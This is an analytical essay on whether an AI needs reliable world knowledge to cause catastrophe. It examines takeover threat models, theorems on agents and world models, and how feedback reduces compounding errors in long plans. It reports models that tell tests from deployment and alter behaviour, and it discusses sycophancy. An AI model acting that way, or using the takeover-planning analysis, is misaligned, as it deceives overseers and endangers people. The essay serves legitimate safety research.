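# Does an AI Need Reliable Knowledge of the World to Cause Catastrophe?

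## The argument, its premises and its terms

Researchers and philosophers have argued for decades over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. The most discussed scenario is takeover, in which an AI deliberately gains control while people try to stop it. Some sceptics doubt that an AI would pursue takeover, and others expect human institutions to contain the AI. A third group argues that AI lacks the knowledge it would need. In their view, taking over the world is a hard practical task, and anyone who attempted it with a poor understanding of how the world works would fail. They add that the AI systems companies now build have a poor understanding and no means of improving it.

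Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI could cause a catastrophe only by carrying out capable plans in the real world.
2. Such plans need reliable knowledge of the world.
3. Current training data cannot supply that knowledge.
4. Current architectures cannot form it.
5. So AI of the current kind cannot cause a catastrophe.

Sceptics emphasise different premises. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has focused on training data, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have focused on architecture. These objections are separate, because a system could be able to learn but lack the data it needs, or have the data but be unable to learn from it. Either defect would be enough, so a sceptic needs only one of premises 3 and 4. A critic has to rebut both, or else refute premise 1 or premise 2, since the argument depends on each of them.

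The premise about data also depends on an unstated assumption that an AI cannot learn after training what its training left out. If an AI system can look things up, or try something and observe the result, it may fill gaps in its training data before it acts. The premise about architecture does not need this assumption, because more input does not help a system that cannot form reliable knowledge from any input. It is therefore a stronger claim and harder to establish.

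### What "AI of the current kind" covers

The systems in question are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers first train to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers don't supply facts about the world separately, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the text contains many descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Practice in predicting the next fragment can therefore also be practice in predicting what happens next. For example, knowing about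 water helps in guessing how a plumbing forum post continues after "I took the tap off without shutting the water".

Developers then train the network further, partly through reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system now learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from other people's records, though often in settings built for the purpose. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build such environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel.

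An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools and observing the results. Developers turn an LLM into an agent by connecting it to a program that executes the commands the LLM writes and sends back the results. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, contrasts agents with oracles, which only answer questions, and adds that developers could turn an oracle into an agent without much difficulty.

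In the theory of agents, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action *a* given the task *g* and the history *h* of what the agent has seen and done. A world model predicts what will follow from an action. In simplified notation, it estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state *s′* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Many researchers, including Zhu, use "world model" more loosely, for any learned representation of an environment that supports prediction or decisions. A policy can contain a world model implicitly, without a separate component for it, just as a cyclist who leans into a bend at the right moment relies on a prediction about balance that she may never have put into words. World knowledge is broader and includes everything a system has learned about the world that can guide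 its actions.

### A premise borrowed from the other side

The people most afraid of AI takeover themselves supply Premise 1, so a sceptic does not have to argue for it. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) gives ten reasons for his fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to do science and engineering across the board. His second reason is that the danger comes from plans, his term for sequences of actions that push the world toward some state that is very hard to reach, and not, as many people suppose, from something murky about agency or self-awareness.

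Bensinger's thought experiment is to draw one plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by their length. All you know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical aim, such as inventing a fast-running computer emulation of a whole human brain. He expects that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone. The danger doesn't depend on malice, because succeeding at so hard a task usually means acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. Humans count as both, because their bodies, food and air are usable material and they might build a rival AI.

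The thought experiment stipulates that the plan works. A sceptic can accept this and still ask whether a system with patchy knowledge would ever produce such a plan. Bensinger said in 2023 that it was not obvious to him that GPT-like systems could scale to a task like brain emulation. He also notes in a footnote that having the mental machinery for a science is different from having the knowledge to do well in it, which is the distinction between premises 4 and 3. Less conveniently for the sceptic, he counts knowledge among the things a successful plan gathers along the way, so the planner need not have all of it at the start.

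Premise 2 also has a precedent in a leading statement of the fear, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which includes a knowledge requirement. Carlsmith limits his concern to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and execute plans "on the basis of models of the world". Those models also represent "with reasonable accuracy" what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people, which he calls strategic awareness.

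Carlsmith also gives the best reason for accepting premise 1. When a nuclear plant melts down, the contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. Similarly, an AI that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but people can notice and contain it because the AI does not work against them. However, Carlsmith concludes that power-seeking is the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour. The sceptic added the "only" in premise 1. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

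Nintil ties danger to knowledge most closely. The essay defines an AGI as an agent that predicts at least as fast as a human and has a vastly more accurate world model, at least in the domains that matter for competition over resources. That definition makes premise 2 nearly true by stipulation. But a definition cannot show that less well-informed systems are harmless, and this one was meant only to pick out systems that would clearly be risky.

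### A sceptical version from late 2025

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticizes two publications from the same year, the forecast *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads both as depending on the same sequence, in which AI improves itself in an accelerating loop, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have lethal aims. He checks this sequence against the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no intractable lethal misalignment.

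In a part of the paper that bears directly on knowledge, El Louadi discusses four technical failings that people cite as early signs of something dangerous. He attributes confabulation, the confident invention of false information, to over-confident pattern completion on incomplete data, not to deceit, and he traces bias to the training text. He sees sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering the user even against the facts, as excessive deference, the opposite of a cold pursuit of power. On alignment, the problem of getting systems to pursue what people want, he grants that difficulties persist but says, without citing any measurement, that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year.

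Much of the diagnosis is fair. A model that makes up a court case is not plotting anything, but that does not show the model is safe. A model that makes things up in one task may still be competent at a harmful one. To get from confabulation to premise 5, a sceptic must also claim that confabulation would wreck a dangerous plan, and El Louadi does not argue for that claim.

His record also stops in November 2025. Three months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities, including models that can tell a test from real use. That is a small part of the awareness he had found missing, and the report still judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities would scale to a loss of control. El Louadi concedes that data through 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration. His table of risks puts misaligned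 superintelligence at "5-10+ years", and he closes by advising readers to assign a low probability to near-term catastrophe. His rhetoric matches premise 5, but he ends up defending a weaker claim.

### Four things "world knowledge" can mean

Carlsmith's example of planning is a trip from New York to San Francisco. Suppose Ana is making that trip for a wedding on Saturday.

She needs facts, such as which airlines fly the route, from which airports and at what times. She also needs to know the effects of her actions, such as what happens if she leaves for the airport at five on a Friday afternoon or books a forty-minute connection in Denver in January. Timetables don't list these effects, so she needs a world model to predict how the world will respond to what she does.

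Ana also needs to know her own situation: she is in Brooklyn, her credit card is near its limit, and her driving licence expired in March. Even if she knew every departure time in the country, the expired licence could stop her at the security desk. Finally, she needs to know the limits of her own knowledge. She knows that she hasn't checked the terminal and that she remembers the schedule from last year, so she looks both up. Another traveller, who knows just as little but feels quite sure of the terminal, doesn't check and misses the flight. Unlike Ana, the other traveller lacks calibration, the technical term for a match between how confident someone is and how often they are right.

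An AI system can do well on one of these and badly on another. The news agency AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the safety report, notes that "hallucinations" (another name for confabulation) have become less common and that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match. Hallucination is a failure of factual knowledge, made worse by poor calibration, while telling a test from real use is a kind of knowledge about one's own situation. A model might therefore invent a reference and, in the same session, correctly work out that someone is testing it.

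For takeover, the second ability matters more. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument as a list of claims, adds the precondition that some AI systems will have situational awareness, meaning that they will be aware that they are AI systems and of whether they are in training or deployment. The invented references that sceptics collect are good evidence about AI systems' factual knowledge and calibration, but hardly any evidence about their situational awareness.

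Calibration is special among the four because it determines how much damage the other gaps do. Neither Ana nor the other traveller knew the terminal, but Ana was aware that she didn't know and spent two minutes looking it up on a phone, while the other traveller missed the wedding.

### Never, not with current methods, or later

"AI will not cause a catastrophe, because it does not know enough" can be a claim about all possible machines, machines built with current methods, or the odds of catastrophe over the next few years. People switch between these claims, although the evidence for each is different.

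Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is not possible, "not ever", in the way that a perpetual motion machine is not possible. They hold that a machine could match human intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, and that this would require a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. They argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system, roughly one that is chaotic, open to its surroundings and always changing its own parts, and that the brain is such a system. They apply this even to the general intelligence of crows, and they kept the core argument in their second edition of 2025.

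A claim of that scope needs a proof, because no list of failed systems could support it, and critics have challenged the book's proof. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the book shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one. In a review, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) distinguishes copying a particular thing from building another of its kind. Forecasters may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will make landfall, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, a machine with human-level intelligence would only need to behave as human intelligence generally does.

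Even a sound proof about human-level intelligence would not by itself establish premise 5, which is about catastrophe. Carlsmith says explicitly that his threshold for danger does not require human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith try to connect the two for one scenario. They argue that a runaway self-improving AI would need human help in its early stages, that getting this help would take persuasive communication in the service of highly complex goals, and that only an AGI could do this. But experiments are needed to find out how well a machine can persuade people.

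The more common position is "not with current methods." *A Bear Case*, a forecasting essay, predicts that no currently known approach will be enough to reach AGI. Evidence for this kind of claim has to be about the methods, such as a theorem about what a type of network can represent, or an experiment in which the same failure persists as developers add data and computing power. A single working system built with the same methods would refute the claim, and even if the claim is true, it no longer applies once developers change their methods.

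In April 2023, Sarah Constantin argued in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* that the main research directions were not on course to give AI adequate world models, a grasp of cause and effect, or goals that survive a change in the system's concepts. She thought generally intelligent AI agents were more than ten years away. She later withdrew the essay's main argument, and in *Rethinking AI* she now thinks that the industry will sooner or later create minds as intelligent as human ones in every sense. She changed her mind mostly because of news about people and money. She had assumed that nobody would pay to train robots in the physical world, and then one robotics company, Figure AI, raised $675 million and another, Skild, reportedly raised close to $300 million. She still maintains that mastery of the physical world must come through interaction with it, so an LLM trained *exclusively* on digital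 data will not invent molecular nanotechnology. This narrower form of the knowledge argument applies only to systems that never get to run an experiment.

The third version is "less likely, or later". Patel describes himself as moderately bearish in the short term and explosively bullish in the long term, and El Louadi's closing advice also fits this version. The relevant evidence is how quickly errors become rarer, or how quickly agents become able to finish longer tasks. Neither a theorem nor a single counterexample can settle the claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports growing evidence for capabilities that could undermine human control, but holds that current capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. That finding is about 2026, and someone who believes any of the three versions could accept it.

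Weaker versions of the claim are less reassuring. One reader of Constantin's 2023 essay objected that someone who thinks AI is very hard to align but a long way off should still be very worried. Bensinger, using rough numbers, similarly says he would still call AGI the largest single risk humanity faces if it were fifty years away, but would be outright optimistic if it were two hundred.

### Reliable about what, and for which plan

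The most important term in the argument is "reliable", which means little until a plan is specified. World knowledge is reliable for a given plan when it is accurate often enough, on the matters the plan depends on, for the plan to succeed. The same knowledge can therefore be reliable for one plan and unreliable for another. Suppose Ana's belief about a flight's departure time is off by twenty minutes. The error ruins her trip if she has a tight connection on Saturday morning, but it makes no difference if she travels on Thursday and flights leave every hour.

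Zhu notes that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose, as a model of the atmosphere does for weather forecasting. Similarly, Bensinger says that the physical world is too complex to simulate in full, so an effective intelligence has to choose which level of detail to think about.

The harm an AI can do also depends on its surroundings. Nintil imagines an AGI, in effect a small data centre, dropped in the Amazon jungle or seventeenth-century London, where it could do little, however much it knew. It becomes dangerous in a society where people can rent computing power almost anonymously and deal with one another through screens, so that a machine can pass for a person.

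People who fear an AI takeover also disagree about how accurate the AI's knowledge would have to be. Carlsmith requires reasonable accuracy about power, while Nintil requires a model of the world vastly better than a human's. The sceptic's case is much easier to make against the higher standard, but premise 2 then starts to look doubtful, since people have seized whole countries with no more than human knowledge.

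Simon finds a version of this problem in Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They argue, in part, that intelligence means coping with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, and that a machine could do so only with models better than anyone can build. Simon questions whether people cope with hurricanes and market crashes. People get by on flawed approximations, and the best of these for hurricanes are computer models. If getting by counts as coping, a machine needs nothing better; otherwise people do not cope either, and human-level intelligence does not require it.

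The conclusion follows only if "reliable" means the same thing in premises 2, 3 and 4, and its meaning can easily shift between them. It is easy to believe that a takeover needs knowledge good enough for the plan in hand, and that current data and architectures cannot provide knowledge that is right about nearly everything, but these are different standards. A sceptic therefore has to name a plan, or a class of plans, and show that current systems would be wrong about the particular things it depends on.

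## Whether competent planning requires an accurate model of the world

Premise 2 holds that a catastrophic plan needs reliable knowledge of the world. Most obviously, a planner needs a world model, because choosing between two actions requires some idea of what each would lead to. But thermostats keep rooms warm and simple robots move across rooms without anything most people would call a model. Researchers have argued since at least 1970 about whether such devices lack a model or have one that is hard to see.

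### Conant and Ashby against Brooks

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and animals, and a regulator is anything that keeps something else within limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that an engineer who wants a good regulator might as well start by building a model of the system, since the regulator will have to be one anyway.

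Their proof supports a weaker claim than their title makes. They count a regulator as good if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem as a claim that the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a coarse copy that lumps many of the system's states into one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the result therefore covers only regulators without needless complexity. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state.

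Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a more damaging objection in *General agents contain world models*. On their reading, Conant and Ashby show only that the regulator's response must be a fixed function of the system's state, and a function that always gives the same response meets that condition. Suppose a building is so draughty that the heating should run at full power whatever the weather, and the caretaker tapes the dial at maximum. No regulator could do better or be simpler, so the taped dial is a model of the building according to the theorem.

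People still accept the slogan despite the objection. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, fully grants that regulation needs internal models, and counts a thermostat as having one. If something that simple has a model, then every AI system has one too, so premise 2 is true but doesn't help a sceptic.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), where he proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the room does not need a stored map of it. It senses, reacts and senses again, and Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could arise from such loops. Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated or robotic creatures, have since produced many that do their tasks with no apparent model. "Model-free" learning systems, which developers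 train to pick good actions without a separate component for predicting results, now handle a wide range of tasks. If Brooks's view holds for planning as well as for simple movement, premise 2 is false, and an AI could be dangerous while knowing rather little about the world, provided it kept observing its surroundings.

Virgo and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides, but it gives up Conant and Ashby's practical lesson. They start with a "good set" of conditions that someone wants to preserve, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the agent and its environment together never leave the good set. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the states of the environment that might accompany it and treat that list as the agent's beliefs. The main result is that these lists change over time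 as a careful reasoner's beliefs would if she could also forget things. In this sense, every good regulator has a model of its environment.

Under the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, even a doorstop has a model, though it has only one internal state and so only one belief, which never changes. They place most interesting systems somewhere between a doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and witness. They conclude that the theorem should not be taken to mean that building a regulator requires building a model first. A device's success does not show that it knows much. To test premise 2, we need a stricter definition of a model, as something that makes predictions that can be wrong, and a definition of competence that demands more than simple tasks like holding a door open.

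### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals in the same environment.

The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P, called the transition probability. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on how wrong each estimate can be.

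A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of *n* simple goals is a goal of depth *n*, and joining such sequences with "or" gives a composite goal. Richens and colleagues use the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot weighs the two options, looking for the engineer if the repair is difficult and trying the repair if the engineer is probably out.

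In this framework, an agent is a policy, regardless of how it was built or trained or whether it reasons. The theorem requires the agent to be competent, which it measures with a failure rate δ. For every composite goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. This standard allows for hard tasks because it is relative. If the best possible robot completes a repair 40% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 has to complete it at least 36% of the time.

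### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot in a plant turns a stiff valve, which opens with probability P on each try. An observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left and succeed if the valve opens at most *k* times in fifty tries, or step right and succeed if the valve opens more than *k* times. The first step commits the robot to one bet. It then makes fifty tries either way, returning to the valve after each one, so the only thing it can do well or badly is pick the likelier bet.

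Stepping right wins when *k* is 0 unless the valve never opens, and stepping left cannot lose when *k* is 50. The observer raises *k* from 0 to 50 and notes the value at which the robot switches from right to left. A perfectly informed robot switches at the median number of openings. If P is 0.3, the median is 15, and the observer can recover P by dividing 15 by 50.

An imperfect robot may switch bets too early or too late, but not by much. With δ = 0.1, it can choose the worse bet only when the two are close, meaning the worse bet has at least about a 47% chance of winning. The observer can repeat the exercise for every state, action and outcome, and fill in the whole table from the robot's choices alone. A robot that bets well enough therefore has the table in its policy in some form.

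Fifty tries make a goal of depth 101, because each try has two parts (get to the valve and turn it, then see the required result) and the opening step adds one. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for every transition in the environment. With δ = 0.1 the largest possible errors are:

| True probability P | n = 11 (5 tries) | n = 101 (50 tries) | n = 1,001 (500 tries) |
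|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

An agent with a low success rate still needs to know a lot about the world if it keeps up that rate on very long tasks. An agent with δ = 0.9 achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate, but if it does so up to depth 1,001, its error for P = 0.5 is at most about 0.07. The bound is about the same for an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101.

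Over short horizons, however, an agent can perform almost optimally with a quite inaccurate model of the world. If the valve in the five-try bets at depth 11 really opens half the time, a robot that put the probability anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.69 would pass every bet at δ = 0.1, because the point at which it switched from right to left would not lower its chance of success. Other goals of the same depth would narrow the range somewhat. Still, an agent within a tenth of optimal performance can have a model far less accurate than the word "reliable" suggests in a sceptic's argument.

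### What a competent agent need not know

In the bottom row of the table, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015. The probability being estimated is only 0.01, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. If the valve opens once in a hundred tries on average, the chance that it never opens in fifty is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. The best bet is therefore that it won't open in those fifty tries, and a robot that believed it was welded shut would make the same bet. That false belief would make a robot do worse than δ = 0.1 allows only from about 75 tries, or depth 151.

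Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions. Under their theorem, such an agent's competence is no evidence that it knows about rare events, though it may still know about them. This gap is serious for a plan that someone might discover. Suppose a step has a 1% chance of alerting a guard. An agent that takes the step once can do almost as well as possible without knowing about the guard, but an agent that has to take it a hundred times cannot.

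Agents that pursue only immediate goals need even less knowledge of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent must achieve its goal with its next action, even a perfect agent's choices put no limit on the transition probabilities. The agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. If all its actions work equally often, every choice is perfect, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. This supports part of Brooks's view, since a purely reactive device can do its job flawlessly without a world model in the strict sense. The result does not cover a takeover, which would require more than one step.

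Their experiment tests whether the method still works on agents that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained ten agents for each length of training, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. At every goal depth they tried, the agents failed completely on some goals. Since the theorem assumes a maximum failure rate over all goals, it guarantees nothing about such agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities, with an average error of 0.171 for the least trained agents on goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most trained ones on goals of depth 200 or more. For the least trained agents, deeper goals reduced the error only to 0.155, presumably because the agents had learned inaccurate probabilities.

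The experiment is a limited test because its agents were model-based. Each one learned an explicit model from its wandering and planned with it, while the observer's algorithm saw only the resulting choices. The result shows that an observer can recover a model that is known to be there, even from an agent that performs unevenly. It leaves open the more interesting question of whether a model-free agent would acquire a model. The theorem implies that a competent enough one must, and Richens and colleagues cite mounting evidence from other researchers that model-free agents may learn implicit world models and even plan.

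### When somebody changes the world

An agent may know all the transition probabilities and still choose badly when something in the environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, studies agents that have to make good decisions after outside interventions, such as someone forcing a variable to a fixed value or adding noise to it. An agent's regret is how far its expected results fall short of the best achievable. In almost all decision problems of the kind studied, low regret across a large enough set of interventions implies that the agent has learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which represents what causes what and how strongly. For small regret, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links.

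Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to find out what it has done. To keep judging correctly who is most at risk, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out decisions with low regret.

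Adapting to changes in the world takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a world that stays the same, as Richens and colleagues note in their later paper. Suppose an agent's table of transitions shows that low air pressure and a low barometer reading always arrive together. The agent can plan with this table alone as long as the barometer works. If somebody jams the needle, the agent also needs to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the other way round, which the table doesn't show.

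This matters most in a takeover, since people who resist will change things on purpose. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not fit a takeover exactly, because it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. They expected that others could lift this restriction, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent performs well under every mixture of a very large class of interventions. Human opponents would manage only some of these, and an agent robust to a smaller set would need a less complete causal model.

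The same theorem lends some support to premise 3, the sceptics' claim about training data. Richens and Everitt point out that passive observations alone generally can't determine the direction of causation without further assumptions or data from interventions. If an agent needs a causal model to cope with interventions, and its training data can't determine which way the causes run, no amount of training on that data will make it robust.

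### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. Real agents often randomise, and hardly any see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that randomise, the theorem also requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise a robot could toss a coin to choose between left and right, win at least half as often as the best possible agent, and reveal nothing about the valve. Below one half, the theorem holds with a looser bound. For δ = 0.1, P = 0.5 and depth 101, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. For P = 0.01 it gives about 0.05, which is five times P. He compares this to tests for prime numbers, where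 a quick randomised method needs less mathematics than the corresponding method without chance.

The extension to limited sight is odder, because it holds even for an agent that sees nothing. For the bets in the proof, moving at random is as good a strategy as any, since a blind robot that keeps moving will eventually have turned the valve fifty times. It could win without ever finding out that it had. Its only real decision is the opening bet, and for that it has to know P.

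Cifuentes acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the framework. He states the goals in terms of the true state of the world. If they were about what the agent observes, a blind agent would need no knowledge of the world to be perfect, since everything would look the same to it whatever happened. The framework also sets no deadline, so the agent isn't penalized for wandering, and he warns that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Both conditions make the theorem harder to apply to takeover, because an AI with human opponents would have to judge its progress by what it could observe and would not have unlimited time.

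Cifuentes's version is stronger than the original in another respect, because it shows that even an agent with less general competence than Richens and colleagues assumed must contain a model. The fifty-try bet combines a huge number of possible sequences of openings and failures, but he shows that an observer can recover the probabilities from choices between just two sequences, such as the valve opening *r* times in a row or failing *s* times in a row.

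*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the assumptions differently, requiring low regret only on average, not on every goal. Even then, an agent that does not see everything must remember enough to tell apart histories that lead to different futures. But the paper also proves that two agents can behave identically on simple bets and still have different predictive states, and that only bets with adjustable thresholds reveal the difference. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that the earlier theorems all concern agents that are explicitly told their task or situation. An agent that has to work this out from experience would carry the relevant knowledge in its memory.

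### One harmful plan is not general competence

All these theorems are about agents that can do many things, but the agent in Premise 2 carries out a catastrophic plan and might be able to do nothing else.

A burglar who has memorised the combination of a safe can open it without knowing how locks work. She could not open another safe, or this one if the owner changed the combination, but until then she can open it as well as any locksmith. An AI that followed a fixed recipe for one harmful act would be in the same position. The recipe would have to be right, and somebody or something would have needed the knowledge to write it, but neither theorem implies that the AI itself has a model of anything beyond the recipe.

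The burglar's recipe stops working if the owner changes the combination. The more a plan has to survive surprises and countermeasures, the less adequate a recipe is and the more the planner has to resemble the general agent in the theorems. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for takeover, where the AI faces opponents over a long period, and least plausible for a single act that nobody can interrupt.

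Even for takeover, the theorems do not require an accurate model of the whole world. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of bets about each transition. An agent that did well on bets about power grids would have to know about power grids, but might know nothing about cooking. This fits the idea that reliability is relative to a plan, and makes premise 2 easier to satisfy than the phrase "an accurate model of the world" suggests.

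When the agent gets the knowledge also matters. The robot in the proof must choose left or right before touching the valve, so it needs to know P in advance. In an ordinary plant, it would try the valve a few times before deciding. Zhu observes that in an unfamiliar environment, an agent's own history stays useful even if the agent can see everything, because past transitions show how the environment works. An agent that has to learn this way would fail the proof's bets and so would not count as competent by the theorem's standard, but it might do perfectly well at tasks that allow practice. Brooks's robots also relied on gathering information during the task, by repeatedly looking at the world.

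### Harm that nobody can undo

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other. Without this assumption, the robot could not keep returning to the valve to make the fifty tries that the bet is about.

The assumption fails in a world where humanity can die out or permanently lose control, because no sequence of actions leads back from extinction. An agent could go through the decisive transition in a takeover only once, so nobody can construct the repeated bets that would reveal what the agent knows about it. A related assumption, that the probabilities never change, also fits badly, because people who have fought off one attempt will behave differently at the next. A modeller could include people's memories in the state, but then the same state would never recur.

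Because of this exclusion, a sceptic cannot cite the theorem as proof that an AI would need an accurate model of how a takeover would go. Someone who fears takeover also cannot use it to argue that an AI with a good record in reversible settings, such as breaking into practice networks, must know what would happen in an irreversible takeover.

The remaining case for thinking that takeover requires an accurate world model is an argument, not a proof. Richens and colleagues note that an animal that must solve a task without repeated attempts, perhaps because a failed attempt would kill it, could not rely on trial and error and would have to know beforehand what to do. An AI that gets a single chance at takeover is in a similar position, which is a good reason to think that it would need more advance knowledge than a system that can fail and try again. It could still practise the parts of the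 plan where failure would have minor consequences. It might also succeed by luck, even if its plan had only a 5% chance of working.

### Competence as evidence of knowledge

Sceptics can draw support from the 2025 theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Real systems are open, complex and unpredictable, and data about them are limited. Where learning an accurate model isn't feasible, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks, and it will have to learn some of what it needs as it goes, no faster than the environment responds. Many AI developers had hoped that model-free training would avoid the need to learn how the world works, but it can't if the theorem carries over to realistic environments.

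However, if general competence requires a world model, then general competence is evidence of a world model. A sceptic who argues that a system can't be competent because it has no model must also accept that a competent system has one. Saying that the system merely predicts text, or that its architecture has no component for simulating events, is then not enough to show that it lacks a model, because Richens and colleagues prove their result for any agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture or training. The claim that a system has no model implies that it will fail at certain tasks, and good enough performance would refute it. Whether today's agents perform that well has to be measured.

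An agent's failures are weaker evidence about its world model than its successes. An agent may have an accurate model and still fail because it plans badly with it, a possibility that Richens and colleagues mention. In their experiment, agents that failed completely on some goals still had the transition probabilities roughly right on average. A list of an AI system's absurd mistakes therefore does not show that it lacks a world model. Success on many long and varied tasks would be good evidence that it has one, at least for the common events in the environments where it succeeds.

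Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information when it plans, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. Researchers can examine a system's internal workings to find out, as some have done with language models. The difference may not matter much to how dangerous a system is, since one that always acts as if it knew how a valve behaves will open the valve as often as one that really knows.

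A sceptic can keep the argument but has to make it more specific. For example, someone who claims that current AI systems have no usable model of how a company's staff respond to a break-in is predicting that these systems would lose bets about it, and other people can test that prediction by setting up the bets.

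## How errors accumulate in long plans and how feedback corrects them

A planner can be right about most things and still fail at a long plan, because the plan may need every step to work. If a plan has *n* steps, and each works with probability *p* independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability *p*ⁿ. Suppose a prisoner's escape takes twenty steps, from getting hold of a file to meeting a driver outside the wall, and he has a 95% chance at each. His chance of escaping is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. He would need about 96.6% at every step for an even chance of escape, and about 99.5% for a 90% chance.

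By these figures, an ambitious plan needs near-perfect knowledge, but only if the first mistake ends the plan. If the prisoner instead notices nine failures in ten and can retry each of those steps once at the same odds, each step works with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.99275, and all twenty work about 86% of the time. He starts out knowing no more about the prison than in the earlier calculation. The improvement comes from feedback, which is information about the result of an action that arrives in time to change the next one.

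Noticing failures matters more than having many attempts. With unlimited attempts at each step, the prisoner's chance of success would rise only from 86% to 90%, because he would still miss one failure in ten. If he noticed every failure, his chance would be 95% with just one retry at each step.
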